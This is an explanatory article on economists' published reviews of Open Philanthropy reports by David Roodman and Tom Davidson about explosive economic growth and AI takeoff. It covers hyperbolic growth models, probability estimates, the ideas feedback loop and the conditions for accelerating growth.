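# What economists said in their published reviews of reports on explosive growth and AI takeoff

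## The three reports, their reviewers and the growth theory they share

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, fast enough to double every 20 to 30 years. For most of history it grew far more slowly. Between 2020 and 2023 the American funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published three reports on whether growth could speed up again by a similar factor, and on how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) might bring that about. David Roodman wrote the first and Tom Davidson the other two; both worked for the funder. The reports' main measure is gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services produced in the world in a year. Davidson defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth of at least 30% a year.

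Open Philanthropy, which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI, wanted to know how large AI's effects might be and when they might come. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of both authors, had estimated in a draft report that "transformative AI", meaning AI that pushes GWP growth to 20–30% a year, was about 50% likely by 2050 and 80% likely by 2100. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls these high probabilities for an extraordinary claim and asks whether economics gives strong reasons to reject them. If economics pointed firmly to 3% growth until 2100, Cotra's estimates would be too high. Davidson was therefore asking only whether explosive growth is plausible. A reviewer could find the analysis balanced and clear and still think 30% growth very unlikely, as Benjamin Jones did in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*.

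### What each report asked and concluded

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) takes estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and fits an equation in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, with random shocks added. In the estimates, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Growth of this sort is hyperbolic, meaning the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case 2047. Davidson reports that the full model's median date for the start of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% interval from 2033 to 2063. The model's median growth rate for 2020 was already 7.1%, more than twice the recent rate.

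A year later Davidson asked whether growth theory supports such extrapolation. Income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, but GWP growth has accelerated over 10,000 years. Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), reconciles the two records with what he calls the ideas feedback loop. More ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems able to replace human workers, including researchers, would restore the loop.

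He adds two arguments that don't depend on this reading of history. The first is that models built to explain growth since 1900 often produce explosive growth once machines can do the work of people. The second is that growth has accelerated before, so even someone who trusts none of the models should hesitate to rule out another acceleration. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He thinks the same of stagnation, because on one theory growth has held steady since 1900 only because the number of researchers rose exponentially, and population forecasts suggest that this rise can't continue.

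In his third report, from 2023, Davidson turned to how fast AI takeoff would be. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. He models it by tracking effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. His main result is a takeoff of about three years. The wiki page *Open Philanthropy*, which collects passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, also gives three years and puts superintelligence within a year after that. However, the blog loosely describes AI going from 20% to 100% "of the economy", while Davidson's definition concerns cognitive work.

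### The probabilities in the 2021 report

Davidson sees at least a 10% chance that AI will drive explosive growth this century. He gets that figure by multiplying two lower bounds: a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives in time for growth to climb to 30% by 2100, and a chance of more than one third that explosive growth happens if it does. He also sees at least a 25% chance of stagnation, which he defines as the world economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100 (growth of about 1.4% a year). His central estimates, which he describes as unstable, are about 25% for explosive growth and about 40% for stagnation.

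An appendix to the full report shows how he reaches the 25%. The calculation begins with a "virtual worker", roughly an AI system that can do whatever a person can do at a computer. In the growth models he studied, the climb to 30% growth could take a few decades even with such AI, so he takes 2080 as the latest useful date for its arrival. (He thinks this conservative and expects the climb to take years.) For the chance of a virtual worker by 2080, Davidson combines three pieces of evidence:

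- Cotra's framework, which estimates when the computation needed for transformative AI will become affordable. He reads it as giving about 50%, below her own best guess of 70%, and gives it a weight of 0.7.
- Surveys of when experts expect high-level machine intelligence, which suggest about 45%. Weight about 0.15.
- His own earlier report on what prior to hold about the arrival of general AI, with a best guess of 15%. Weight about 0.15.

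The weighted average is 44%, which he rounds to 45%.

He then gives an 80% chance that such AI would have a strong tendency to cause explosive growth. He started with 80% confidence in theories that trace growth to new ideas, and raised the figure to 90% because several rival theories give the same result. He cut it back to 80% because all of these theories describe economies that need human workers and may fail in one that doesn't. He also allows a 25% chance that an unanticipated bottleneck, a task or resource that is hard to improve and hard to replace, prevents explosive growth. The probability of explosive growth given such AI is therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Multiplying this by 45% gives 27%, close to his stated central estimate. He adds that he would have put the conditional probability at 75% if he had estimated it directly.

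The bottleneck figure has the least support. Davidson writes that he did very little research on the question, and Jones challenges him most strongly on it because he thinks bottlenecks largely determine the outcome. The result is also sensitive to this figure. Someone who agreed with every other number but put the chance of a blocking bottleneck at 75% would get 9%, just under Davidson's lower bound.

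Later accounts sometimes misreport these figures. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), an Open Philanthropy-supported review of the same arguments, gives Davidson's probability of explosive growth, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, as 30%. He actually put it at more than one third at minimum, with a central estimate of about 60%.

### How the reviews came about

Davidson sent drafts of the 2021 report to people with relevant expertise and published the reviews by those who gave permission. He lists eight of these reviews in the report's last main appendix and warns that he updated the report significantly after some were written. Four of the eight reviewers read the final version.

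| Reviewer | Field | Version read |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | Economics of innovation | Final |
| Dietrich Vollrath | Economic growth; author of *Fully Grown*, on slower growth in the United States | Final |
| Paul Gaggl | Macroeconomics, including automation and labour | Final |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Economics, including growth and existential risk | Final |
| Anton Korinek | Economics of AI | Draft |
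| Jakub Growiec | Growth theory | Draft |
| Philip Trammell | Economic theory, including growth under advanced AI | Draft |
| Ben Garfinkel | AI governance; author of a study of whether economic history points toward a singularity | Draft |

Others commented without a review on the list. Davidson thanks Chad Jones, the Stanford economist whose growth models he relies on throughout, for helpful comments, and Roodman and the researcher Carl Shulman for reviewing drafts in depth. (Chad Jones and Benjamin Jones are different people who have written together; "Jones" on its own below means Benjamin.)

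Korinek's review, *Comments on GWP Growth*, includes the questions Davidson sent him. Davidson asked whether it makes sense to ask about 30% growth by 2100, whether the draft missed any important considerations, and whether its arguments were clear and convincing. He also asked whether models of steady growth need some parameter to take one exact value, how seriously to take models that extrapolate the long acceleration, and whether to trust their forecasts only if output can once again enlarge the supply of labour. Finally, he asked whether he should publish the report, which he planned to do unless a game-changing objection came up. Korinek thought the report would be a useful contribution with some generalisations and qualifications.

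These questions invite criticism of the argument's structure more than of its numbers. Korinek thought the draft focused too much on labour, when what matters is the returns to all the inputs that an economy can build up. He also found the summary unclear about where growth comes from in different kinds of model. Davidson says in notes between Korinek's paragraphs that he revised the report on both points, so an objection in a review of a draft may not apply to the published version. Korinek also says that he did not go through the entire report in detail, so his silence on a step is weak evidence that he accepted it.

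Jones's review was instead an essay followed by a written exchange with Davidson. Jones gives no probabilities of his own, but he explains why he intuitively considers explosive growth much less likely than the report suggests. Davidson later agreed in a forum comment that two of the reviewers, including Jones, assign much lower probabilities to explosive growth than he does.

That gap affects how to read Christensen's 2018 survey of experts, which Davidson discusses. The experts' mean forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and every one of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Davidson discounts the result because the respondents rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10, nobody asked them about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely, and they saw figures for growth since 1900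 but nothing about the longer acceleration or about AI. The last complaint is fair, and better prompts might have changed some answers. But Jones had the whole argument, including the long-run data, and still found 30% growth very unlikely, so missing information can't fully explain economists' doubts.

Davidson chose the eight reviewers, so they are not a representative sample of the profession either. Several of them had written the literature he was using. He draws on a paper by Jones, Chad Jones and Philippe Aghion for his models of automation, on a draft survey by Trammell and Korinek for growth under advanced AI, and on Growiec for the exact conditions that steady growth requires. Their work in this area makes these reviewers well placed to catch errors, and probably more willing than most economists to take the question seriously. Korinek later worked with Davidson. *Efficiency vs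 Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2026 working paper by the two of them, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden on when automating AI research produces explosive growth.

The list of eight covers only the 2021 report. Davidson gives the fullest assessment of Roodman's model in these documents, testing its forecast against other extrapolations of the same data. The 2023 report has its own reviews, and readers also commented on it. Trent Kannegieter studied it, presented his findings to Davidson and, with Davidson's encouragement, posted five arguments for longer timelines.

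### Growth rates, inputs and returns

All three reports use the same small body of growth theory, and most of the reviewers' objections make sense only to a reader who knows it. The theory starts with compounding. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. Over 25 years, 3% growth roughly doubles the economy and 30% growth multiplies it about 700 times.

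A production function is an equation that gives the output an economy gets from its inputs. The usual inputs are labour (L), capital (K), which covers machines, buildings and other durable equipment, and the level of technology (A). A common form is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to capital. Suppose α is one third. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%. Doubling capital and labour together doubles it, which economists call constant returns to scale: a second set of factories with a second set of workers makes as much again. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, and this is a case of increasing returns.

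Technology has this effect because everyone can use an idea at once, a property economists call non-rivalry. A second factory needs its own machines and staff, but it can work from the same blueprint as the first without limiting anyone else's use of it.

Capital on its own has decreasing returns, which Davidson illustrates with laptops. A billion new laptops, given to the workers who would benefit most, would raise world output noticeably. Another billion would raise it somewhat less, and after ten billion, the next billion would hardly raise it at all, because there would be too few people to use them. An AI system that could do a person's work on a laptop would remove that limit.

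How returns affect growth depends on whether output feeds back into the inputs. An input is accumulable if investing output increases its stock. Capital is the standard example. Each year an economy invests a fraction s of its output Y in new capital and loses a fraction δ of its existing capital K to wear, so capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ. If returns are decreasing, Y/K falls as capital accumulates, and growth from this source fades. In the textbook Solow-Swan model, income per person therefore keeps growing only because technology improves, at a steady rate that the modeller assumes. Economists call such a model exogenous because the source of growth lies outside it. They call a model endogenous if it is meant to explain that source.

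One of the simplest endogenous models is Marvin Frankel's, from 1962, which Davidson uses to show how much hangs on returns. Frankel supposed that firms learn by doing, so that technology improves as a by-product of building up capital: A is proportional to K^η, where η measures how much they learn. Put that into the production function, hold labour fixed, and capital grows at the rate

c × K^(α+η−1) − δ

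where c is a constant. Everything now depends on the sum α + η. Below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows as capital accumulates. At exactly 1, capital drops out of the expression and growth is constant, which is to say exponential. Above 1, every addition to capital raises the growth rate.

This third case produces the infinities. If α + η = 1.5 and capital does not wear out, each doubling of capital multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 years, the second takes 21 and the third 15, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 102 years in total. No real economy could follow this curve to its end. Korinek accepts that physical limits would intervene, but thinks it is worth taking seriously the potential for growth to accelerate over time spans that matter to people.

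Frankel's model has one input that can be accumulated, but Korinek states the rule for all the inputs an economy can accumulate, taken together. Decreasing returns to them give no lasting growth unless something outside the model drives it, constant returns give exponential growth, and increasing returns give accelerating growth. He adds that with constant returns, steady population growth from outside the model is enough to make growth accelerate. In Frankel's equation, the constant c includes the amount of labour, so if labour keeps rising, the growth rate rises with it even when α + η is exactly 1.

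For any past or future period, Korinek would therefore ask which inputs matter for production, which of them the economy can accumulate, and what returns those inputs have together. Davidson liked this framing and rewrote the report around it.

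## Whether past acceleration supports a forecast of faster growth

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) compares two ways to forecast growth. An "inside view" reasons from the details of the case. On this view, world growth should settle at 2.5% or less, because population growth will slow by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection, and income per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. An "outside view" leaves out those details and forecasts from how much growth has changed in the past. Roodman wanted to see what the outside view would add, and he doesn't claim that it should override the inside view.

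### Roodman's equation and his data

The core of the model is one line:

growth rate of GWP = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, s is a constant that reflects how much output the world reinvests and how productively, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0.

Two imaginary economies show the difference. Both start with an output of 1 and growth of 1% a year, compounded continuously. B is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so the second economy's growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles.

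| Year | Output, exponential | Output, hyperbolic | Growth rate, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 | 4% |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 8 | 8% |
| 93.75 | 2.55 | 16 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

The early part of a curve of accelerating growth looks much like ordinary growth. The two are still fairly close after 50 years, so it takes a long record to tell them apart.

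Roodman's full equation adds a random shock at every instant and a constant rate of loss, since machines wear out and societies sometimes lose skills. The effects of shocks persist, so an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years also delays whatever the wheel would have made possible. Roodman hoped that this randomness would make infinite output possible but not certain. He tied the size of the shocks to Y in a way that kept the equation solvable, and he warns that this may misstate how random history has been.

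The preferred series for world output in Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. For population before 1500, Roodman relies on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and he quotes their comment on the early figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Income per person comes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who offers only two estimates before 1500, for the years 1 and 1000. For years between estimates, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. This assumption can cause errors. In his series, income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, though historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

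These are the average growth rates in his series over longer stretches, with the number of times GWP doubled in each:

| Period | Growth per year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.3 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 3.5 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 1.8 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.6 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 1.2 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 0.5 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 0.9 |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 1.9 |
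| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9 |
| 1950–2019 | 3.9% | 3.8 |

Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving aside losses and shocks, each doubling of gross world product then raises the growth rate by about 47%, and the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. The model's date for output reaching infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Even with random shocks, the chance in the model that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, starting from 2019.

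### How much weight the date can bear

Without the loss term and the shocks, the model's output becomes infinite in 1 / (B × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. That is about 25 years at the model's growth rate of 7.1%. At the actual rate of about 3%, it is 60 years, which moves the date to about 2080. Roodman's date is therefore so early largely because his equation overstates current growth.

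The predicted date also depends on the data used. Roodman's median year was 2031 with data through 2000 and 2047 with data through 2019. It also ranges from 2041 to 2073 depending on whether he includes annual figures after 1950 and three very rough estimates from before 10,000 BCE. All of these dates fall within this century.

Roodman also tested the equation by fitting it only to data from before a given date and comparing its predictions with what came next. Gross world product (GWP) was above the 90th percentile of the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been low compared with the predictions since 1990. Roodman takes this as strong evidence that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and he notes that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would suggest.

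A statistical test decisively rejected exponential growth in favour of the hyperbola, but exponential growth was easy to reject because the test assumed a single growth rate for the whole 12,000 years. Roodman did not run the same test against the serious alternative, a long period of slow growth followed by a break around the Industrial Revolution.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar forecast. They fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026. It fitted the past well but failed within a decade, because people in richer countries stopped turning extra income into more children. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

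Roodman does not believe output will become infinite either. He takes the infinity as a sign that the equation is being applied outside the conditions in which it works, and he names several things it omits. New technology takes time to spread, which would make the projected output enormous rather than infinite. People would change how much they invest as circumstances changed. Growth may also use up natural resources. When he added resource depletion to a simulation with several inputs, output rose sharply and then collapsed to zero.

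He concludes that the human economy is unstable over long periods and that GWP might "spike or plunge", with AI as the most plausible cause of a spike. His evidence supports this much looser claim better than it supports a forecast of 2047.

### Another tenfold rise

Growth has sped up before, so it might again. Davidson calls this argument the "ignorance story", and it doesn't require fitting a curve to the data. Growth has already risen tenfold twice, from 0.03% to 0.3% a year and then to 3%, so on this argument nobody should rule out another tenfold rise, to 30%. Looking at the raw data alone, Davidson would give some weight to both the recent steady growth and the long acceleration. He trusts the steady trend more for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gives the acceleration more weight as the forecast gets longer.

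An obvious objection to forecasting faster growth is that the richest countries' growth has not sped up since 1900 and has slowed over the past 20 years. In his summary, Davidson answers that growth also seems to have slowed in the thousand years after 1 CE, and later became much faster than ever before. So 120 years of steady growth can't show whether growth will speed up again.

Jones accepts that growth accelerated a great deal but thinks a ratio is the wrong way to measure the acceleration, because the result depends almost entirely on which ancient growth rate is used. Growth of 3% a year is 10 times a starting rate of 0.3% and 100 times a starting rate of 0.03%, and the ratio is infinite if growth started at zero. If these ratios were precedents for the future, history would support forecasts of 30% growth, 300% growth or infinite growth. The rise in percentage points is about 3 from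 any of these starting rates. Jones therefore thinks history shows that an economy can add about 3 points to its growth rate but has never added close to 30.

He has good support for the claim that growth started near zero, and it doesn't depend on ancient statistics. The economist Lant Pritchett pointed out in 1997 that people cannot live below a certain level of consumption. Jones puts American income today at about 100 times that level. If income per person had always grown at 2% a year, Americans would have been at the starvation threshold around 1790, and everyone before them would have been too poor to survive. For most of history, growth in income per person must have been close to zero. (Total output could still grow, because populations did.)

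Davidson agreed with the direction of this criticism and said it made him less inclined to rely on the ratio, but he still found the argument somewhat persuasive. He gave the example of two economists in 1600. The first, who turned out to be right, says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so nobody should dismiss another tenfold rise. The second replies that the ratio is sensitive to the ancient growth rate, that history shows only that growth can rise by 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would be crazy.

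The story shows that past increases in growth are a poor guide to how large future ones can be. But Davidson picked a starting date from which the optimist's guess came true, and even then it took about 300 years. An economist in the year 1 CE could have pointed to a more than twentyfold rise in growth, from 0.005% to 0.13%, but growth averaged only 0.04% over the next thousand years. Anyone who extended the population trend in 1960 was wrong much sooner. A rule that works from 1600 but fails from other dates is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't help predict when growth will rise. The second economist in the story is also closer to calling 3% growth impossible, whereas Jones had called 30% growth very unlikely.

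Davidson's other reply was that an ancient growth rate should count only if societies sustained it for several consecutive doublings of GWP. This excludes zero, since an economy that isn't growing never doubles. It also excludes the 0.005% rate in the earliest period of Roodman's data, when GWP grew by only about a quarter in 5,000 years.

But the rule does not lead to a ratio of ten. Between 5000 and 1000 BCE, GWP doubled about three and a half times at an average of 0.06% a year. Growth of 3% is 50 times that, and another 50-fold rise would mean growth of 150% a year. The 0.3% that Davidson uses barely meets his own test, because GWP doubled only about twice at roughly that pace, between 1400 and 1820. He could fairly answer that ten is the cautious choice. Still, a weaker form of Jones's complaint holds, because the rule excludes infinite ratios but allows a wide range of finite ones,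 and the historical record gives no reason to choose 30% in particular.

### Which forecast should be the default

Vollrath, the growth economist among the reviewers, objected to the report's starting point. He read it as assuming explosive growth, because growth has risen from century to century, and then considering whether there was reason to doubt that assumption. He would instead start from the world's growth rate since about 1850, 1–4% a year, and require anyone who expects something else to show why it is plausible.

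Vollrath illustrated the danger of extrapolating from past growth with his daughter, who tripled in weight in her first year. He wrote that at that rate she would have weighed about 2.7 billion pounds at 18, which is correct for a baby born at about 7 pounds, but she actually weighed barely over 100. Theories of how bodies develop predict a child's weight far better than her first year does, and Vollrath thinks theories of economic growth are likewise a better guide than an extrapolated curve. Those theories rest on plausible mechanisms, and he finds it very hard to get explosive growth out of them.

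The example extends a constant growth rate, so it also counts against extending 3% growth forever just because it has lasted a century. Vollrath argues that a forecaster needs a reason to extend any trend, and he thinks there is one for the modern trend.

Roodman's partial answer is that his equation is more than a curve fitted to data, because it is a special case of standard growth models in which society reinvests output in every input, including people and technology. But those models assume that more output leads to more people, and by Davidson's own account that stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. The theory therefore justifies extending the curve only if something else, such as AI workers, takes the place of the additional people.

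Davidson replied to Vollrath that he had meant to contrast the two trends as possible defaults, and he edited the abstract to make this clearer. Vollrath suggested opening instead with the 2% growth that economists treat as normal, and then asking whether AI could remove the limits they take for granted. The choice between the trends matters little for the next decade or two, because Davidson also trusts the steady trend more over short periods, but it matters a lot for 2100, where he gives more weight to the long acceleration.

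Korinek was wary of both defaults. He wrote that models of whole economies are very high-level descriptions of emergent phenomena, patterns that arise from countless smaller interactions and that economists do not fully understand. Nobody knows how long such a pattern will last. He compared economic growth with the size of living things. All organisms were single cells for billions of years, then multicellular life brought a sudden increase in size, and dinosaurs eventually followed. Someone who extended that curve would expect animals to be tall enough by now to touch the moon.

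He also thought the long acceleration might come from several separate economic processes that happened to form a roughly smooth curve as one followed another. The steady growth of the past two centuries could be a similar coincidence. He would therefore put some weight on steady growth continuing, some on acceleration, and a significant amount on neither. Davidson agreed and revised the report to say that all growth models may omit something important. This widens the range of outcomes in both directions, since it also weakens the case for expecting 3% growth until 2100.

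Davidson asked Korinek whether models of accelerating growth could help predict when transformative AI will arrive, given that their forecasts apply only if AI can already do the work of people. Korinek said they could not. Economists could predict its arrival from past growth only if technology had slowly and steadily become better at replacing labour over the past two centuries, and he saw no clear sign of this in the data. So a date like Roodman's 2047 is not evidence of when such AI will exist.

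### Smooth acceleration or a single break

The tenfold argument is stronger if growth has been speeding up for thousands of years than if it jumped once. If the ideas feedback loop drove the acceleration, as Davidson thinks, it was gradual and could resume. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on long-run growth instead describe a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution. In a model Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott proposed in 2002, for example, an economy first depends on land. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Once technology is good enough, firms find it profitable to switch to methods that need less land, and growth rises. An economy can make that switch only once. Davidson accepts that models like this give less reason to expect AI to raise growth. Korinek prefers to explain the acceleration by a structural break at the Industrial Revolution.

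The early data can't establish whether growth accelerated smoothly before modern times. Garfinkel argued in his study of economic history that estimates for the distant past are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration. Davidson concedes in his summary that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. Even taken at face value, Roodman's figures give only modest support for a smooth curve over that time. Growth averaged 0.06% a year between 5000 and 1000 BCE and 0.17% between 1000 and 1500 CE, about a threefold rise with a long slump in the middle. His fitted equation implies a rise of six or seven times between the same two periods. Random shocks could explain the gap, but it could also mean that growth didn't follow a smooth curve.

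Roodman tested whether errors in the old data affect his results. He multiplied the oldest figure by about 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, then shrank them in the same way. The median year moved only to 2043 and 2050. This is reassuring if historians have consistently guessed too low or too high. But both adjustments taper off smoothly, so a gradual acceleration stays gradual. They can't show whether growth was flat for six thousand years and then jumped.

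The best independent evidence for the gradual view comes from the economist Michael Kremer. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120. This supports the idea that more people produce more ideas, but it doesn't show how smoothly world growth rose, and there could still have been a break at the Industrial Revolution. Davidson similarly thinks that important structural changes happened around then, but that ideas and population played a large part in the earlier acceleration.

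A forecast can reject the smooth curve and still predict very fast growth. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled world output as a sequence of exponential phases, each faster than the last. As Roodman describes it, Hanson projected the next phase from the earlier ones and suggested that output would then double in a matter of days. That is far faster than Davidson's 30% a year, and the projection rests on very few past transitions. The forecast depends on whether the Industrial Revolution was one step in a series or an event that can't repeat, and the growth record alone is too short to settle that.

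Jones wrote that growth had clearly accelerated a lot, whether smoothly or in a jump. Korinek also takes the potential for acceleration seriously. Vollrath accepted that nobody can dismiss explosive growth just because it has never happened, since someone in 1750 would have forecast zero growth from all the available evidence. But he added that this isn't an argument for expecting explosive growth. Davidson had similarly conceded to Jones that the tenfold argument was far from proving that 30% growth is possible.

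## Ideas, accumulable inputs and increasing returns

Vollrath wanted forecasts to be based on a mechanism instead of an extrapolated curve. The ideas feedback loop is such a mechanism, and the reviewers accepted it more readily than any other step in Davidson's argument. The condition under which the loop speeds up growth can be stated in one line and checked with published estimates alone.

### How research becomes growth

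Chad Jones introduced the usual equation for the discovery of ideas in 1995:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier to find, as better instruments do. If φ is negative, new ideas get harder to find because researchers found the easy ones first. Vollrath pointed Davidson to another reason why research gets harder, from Benjamin Jones's work on innovation: researchers have to master a growing body of knowledge before they can add to it.

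Economists call models built on this equation semi-endogenous. They assume that φ is below 1, so that each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the one before. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ × A^(φ−1). Better technology pulls this rate down and more researchers push it up. The two effects cancel when technology grows at a yearly rate of

λn / (1 − φ)

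where n is the growth rate of the research workforce. An economy drifts toward this rate from either side. If technology is growing faster, ideas get harder to find more quickly than new researchers arrive, and growth slows. If it is growing more slowly, the researchers gain ground.

The formula includes neither saving nor the share of people who do research. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), which develops a model of this kind, confirms that population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving and research effort mainly affect how rich the economy is at any given time. A country that moves more of its people into research grows faster for a while, then returns to its old growth rate at a higher level of income.

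The ratio λ/(1−φ) is the return to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that this ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by that of research input on a steady growth path. Davidson takes his figure from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who compared research effort in the United States with productivity growth during the 20th century. Their data imply that φ is −2.1 if λ is 1. The return to research is then 1/3.1, or 0.32, so research input must grow about three times as fast as technology. Each time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes about 8.6 times as much research.

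Davidson considers this estimate conservative compared with others. The assumed value of λ has little effect on the return, because the data mainly determine the ratio λ/(1 − φ). If λ were 0.5, the same growth rates would imply a φ of about −0.55 and the same return of 0.32.

### The condition for accelerating growth

Davidson asks the reader to imagine that Google announces robots able to do anything a human worker can do, at lower cost. An economy could then buy workers as it buys machines. Call the combined stock of machines and AI systems X, and suppose that a constant part of it makes goods and the rest does research. Output is then

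Y = A × X^β

where β is the share of production that depends on inputs the economy can accumulate. The remaining share, 1−β, belongs to inputs it cannot enlarge, such as land. Energy might be another, at least for a while, since Korinek suggested that access to it could limit the growth of advanced AI systems in the short term.

If the economy invests a fraction s of its output in X, and nothing wears out, X grows at the rate s × Y/X, which equals

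s × A × X^(β−1)

This rate falls as machines and AI systems crowd onto the same land, and rises as technology improves. To keep it constant, technology has to grow 1−β times as fast as X. But X now does the research as well, so the idea equation applies with X in place of L, and technology tends to grow λ/(1−φ) times as fast as X. Research therefore more than makes up for the crowding if

λ/(1−φ) > 1−β

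When the inequality holds, technology improves fast enough to raise the return on investment. X then grows faster, which speeds up research and raises the return again. When the inequality is reversed, crowding outweighs the gains from technology and growth fades. Growth is steady only if the two sides are exactly equal, and nothing in the model makes them equal.

Doubling X illustrates this numerically. With fixed inputs at 10% of production, β is 0.9, and doubling X multiplies output by 1.87 if technology is unchanged. Doubling research effort eventually makes technology about 25% better. Together they multiply output by 2.33, which is more than double, so the economy can enlarge X faster than before. With fixed inputs at 40%, the same calculation gives 1.52 × 1.25 = 1.90, so output less than doubles and growth slows.

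A reader who wants a proof can track g, the growth rate of X. The economy settles onto a path along which technology grows at a constant multiple of g, and on that path

dg/dt = k × g², where k = [λ − (1−φ)(1−β)] / (2−φ)

The value of g reaches infinity only if k is positive, which is true exactly when the inequality holds. It then takes 1/(k × g) years, where g is the present value. Davidson reports the same condition, with the terms rearranged, for Kremer's 1993 model, in which the number of people, rather than machines, rises with output.

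The condition also makes more precise the rule that Davidson adopted from Korinek, that growth accelerates when there are increasing returns to accumulable inputs. The equation for Y always has increasing returns to A and X together, because doubling both more than doubles output for any positive β. Growth still fades in the 40% case, because increasing returns in production are not enough if ideas get harder to find too quickly. Davidson allows for this by adding that very steep diminishing returns to research would prevent acceleration.

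### Direction and speed

An economy can meet the condition and still take a very long time to reach 30% growth. With fixed inputs at 10%, λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, k is only 0.17. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 10%, compared with about 46% in Roodman's fitted equation. On this path, an economy would take a little over 200 years to reach 30% growth if it started at 3%, and about 46 years if it started at 10%.

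The initial growth rate matters so much because cheap AI workers could raise growth immediately. If a robot costs little and produces a lot, output is high relative to the cost of X, so investment increases X quickly from the first year. Davidson's cautious assumption that growth could take a few decades to reach 30% depends on such a jump, or on better returns to research than Bloom and co-authors found. Growth would have to start at about 13% to reach 30% in 30 years on this path.

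For the same reason, growth in the 40% case fades slowly. There k is −0.06, so an economy that somehow began at 20% growth would take about 80 years to slow to 10%, if nothing wore out. The inequality therefore shows whether growth will speed up or slow down, but it isn't enough on its own to predict decades of fast growth or to rule them out.

### People as an accumulable input until about 1880

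Davidson uses the same theory to explain why growth once accelerated and then stopped accelerating. In this theory, people were an accumulable input as long as more food let more of them survive. That ended in the richest countries around 1880, when fertility fell in what demographers call the demographic transition. After that, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population.

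Two models show how this could happen. Davidson describes one that Chad Jones published in 2001, in which very poor families barely replace themselves. As incomes rise, fewer people die young, and parents can feed themselves with less work, which leaves more time for children. Population growth speeds up, the larger population finds more ideas, and incomes rise faster still. Eventually wages are high enough that people prefer extra work to extra children, and population growth falls back to a minimum rate that Jones assumes. That rate then determines the long-run growth of technology and income.

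In the other model, which Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000, parents respond to technology itself. Rapid progress makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them more. At first this speeds up innovation, because better-educated people have more ideas. Later, smaller families slow it down. If progress slows too much, education becomes less valuable and families grow again, so the growth rate keeps returning to the same level.

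Neither model could produce 30% growth even without a demographic transition. Chad Jones assumes that each child takes a fixed amount of a parent's time, which limits the birth rate. An economy that buys AI systems has no such limit, so Davidson expects the constraints on growth in both models to stop applying.

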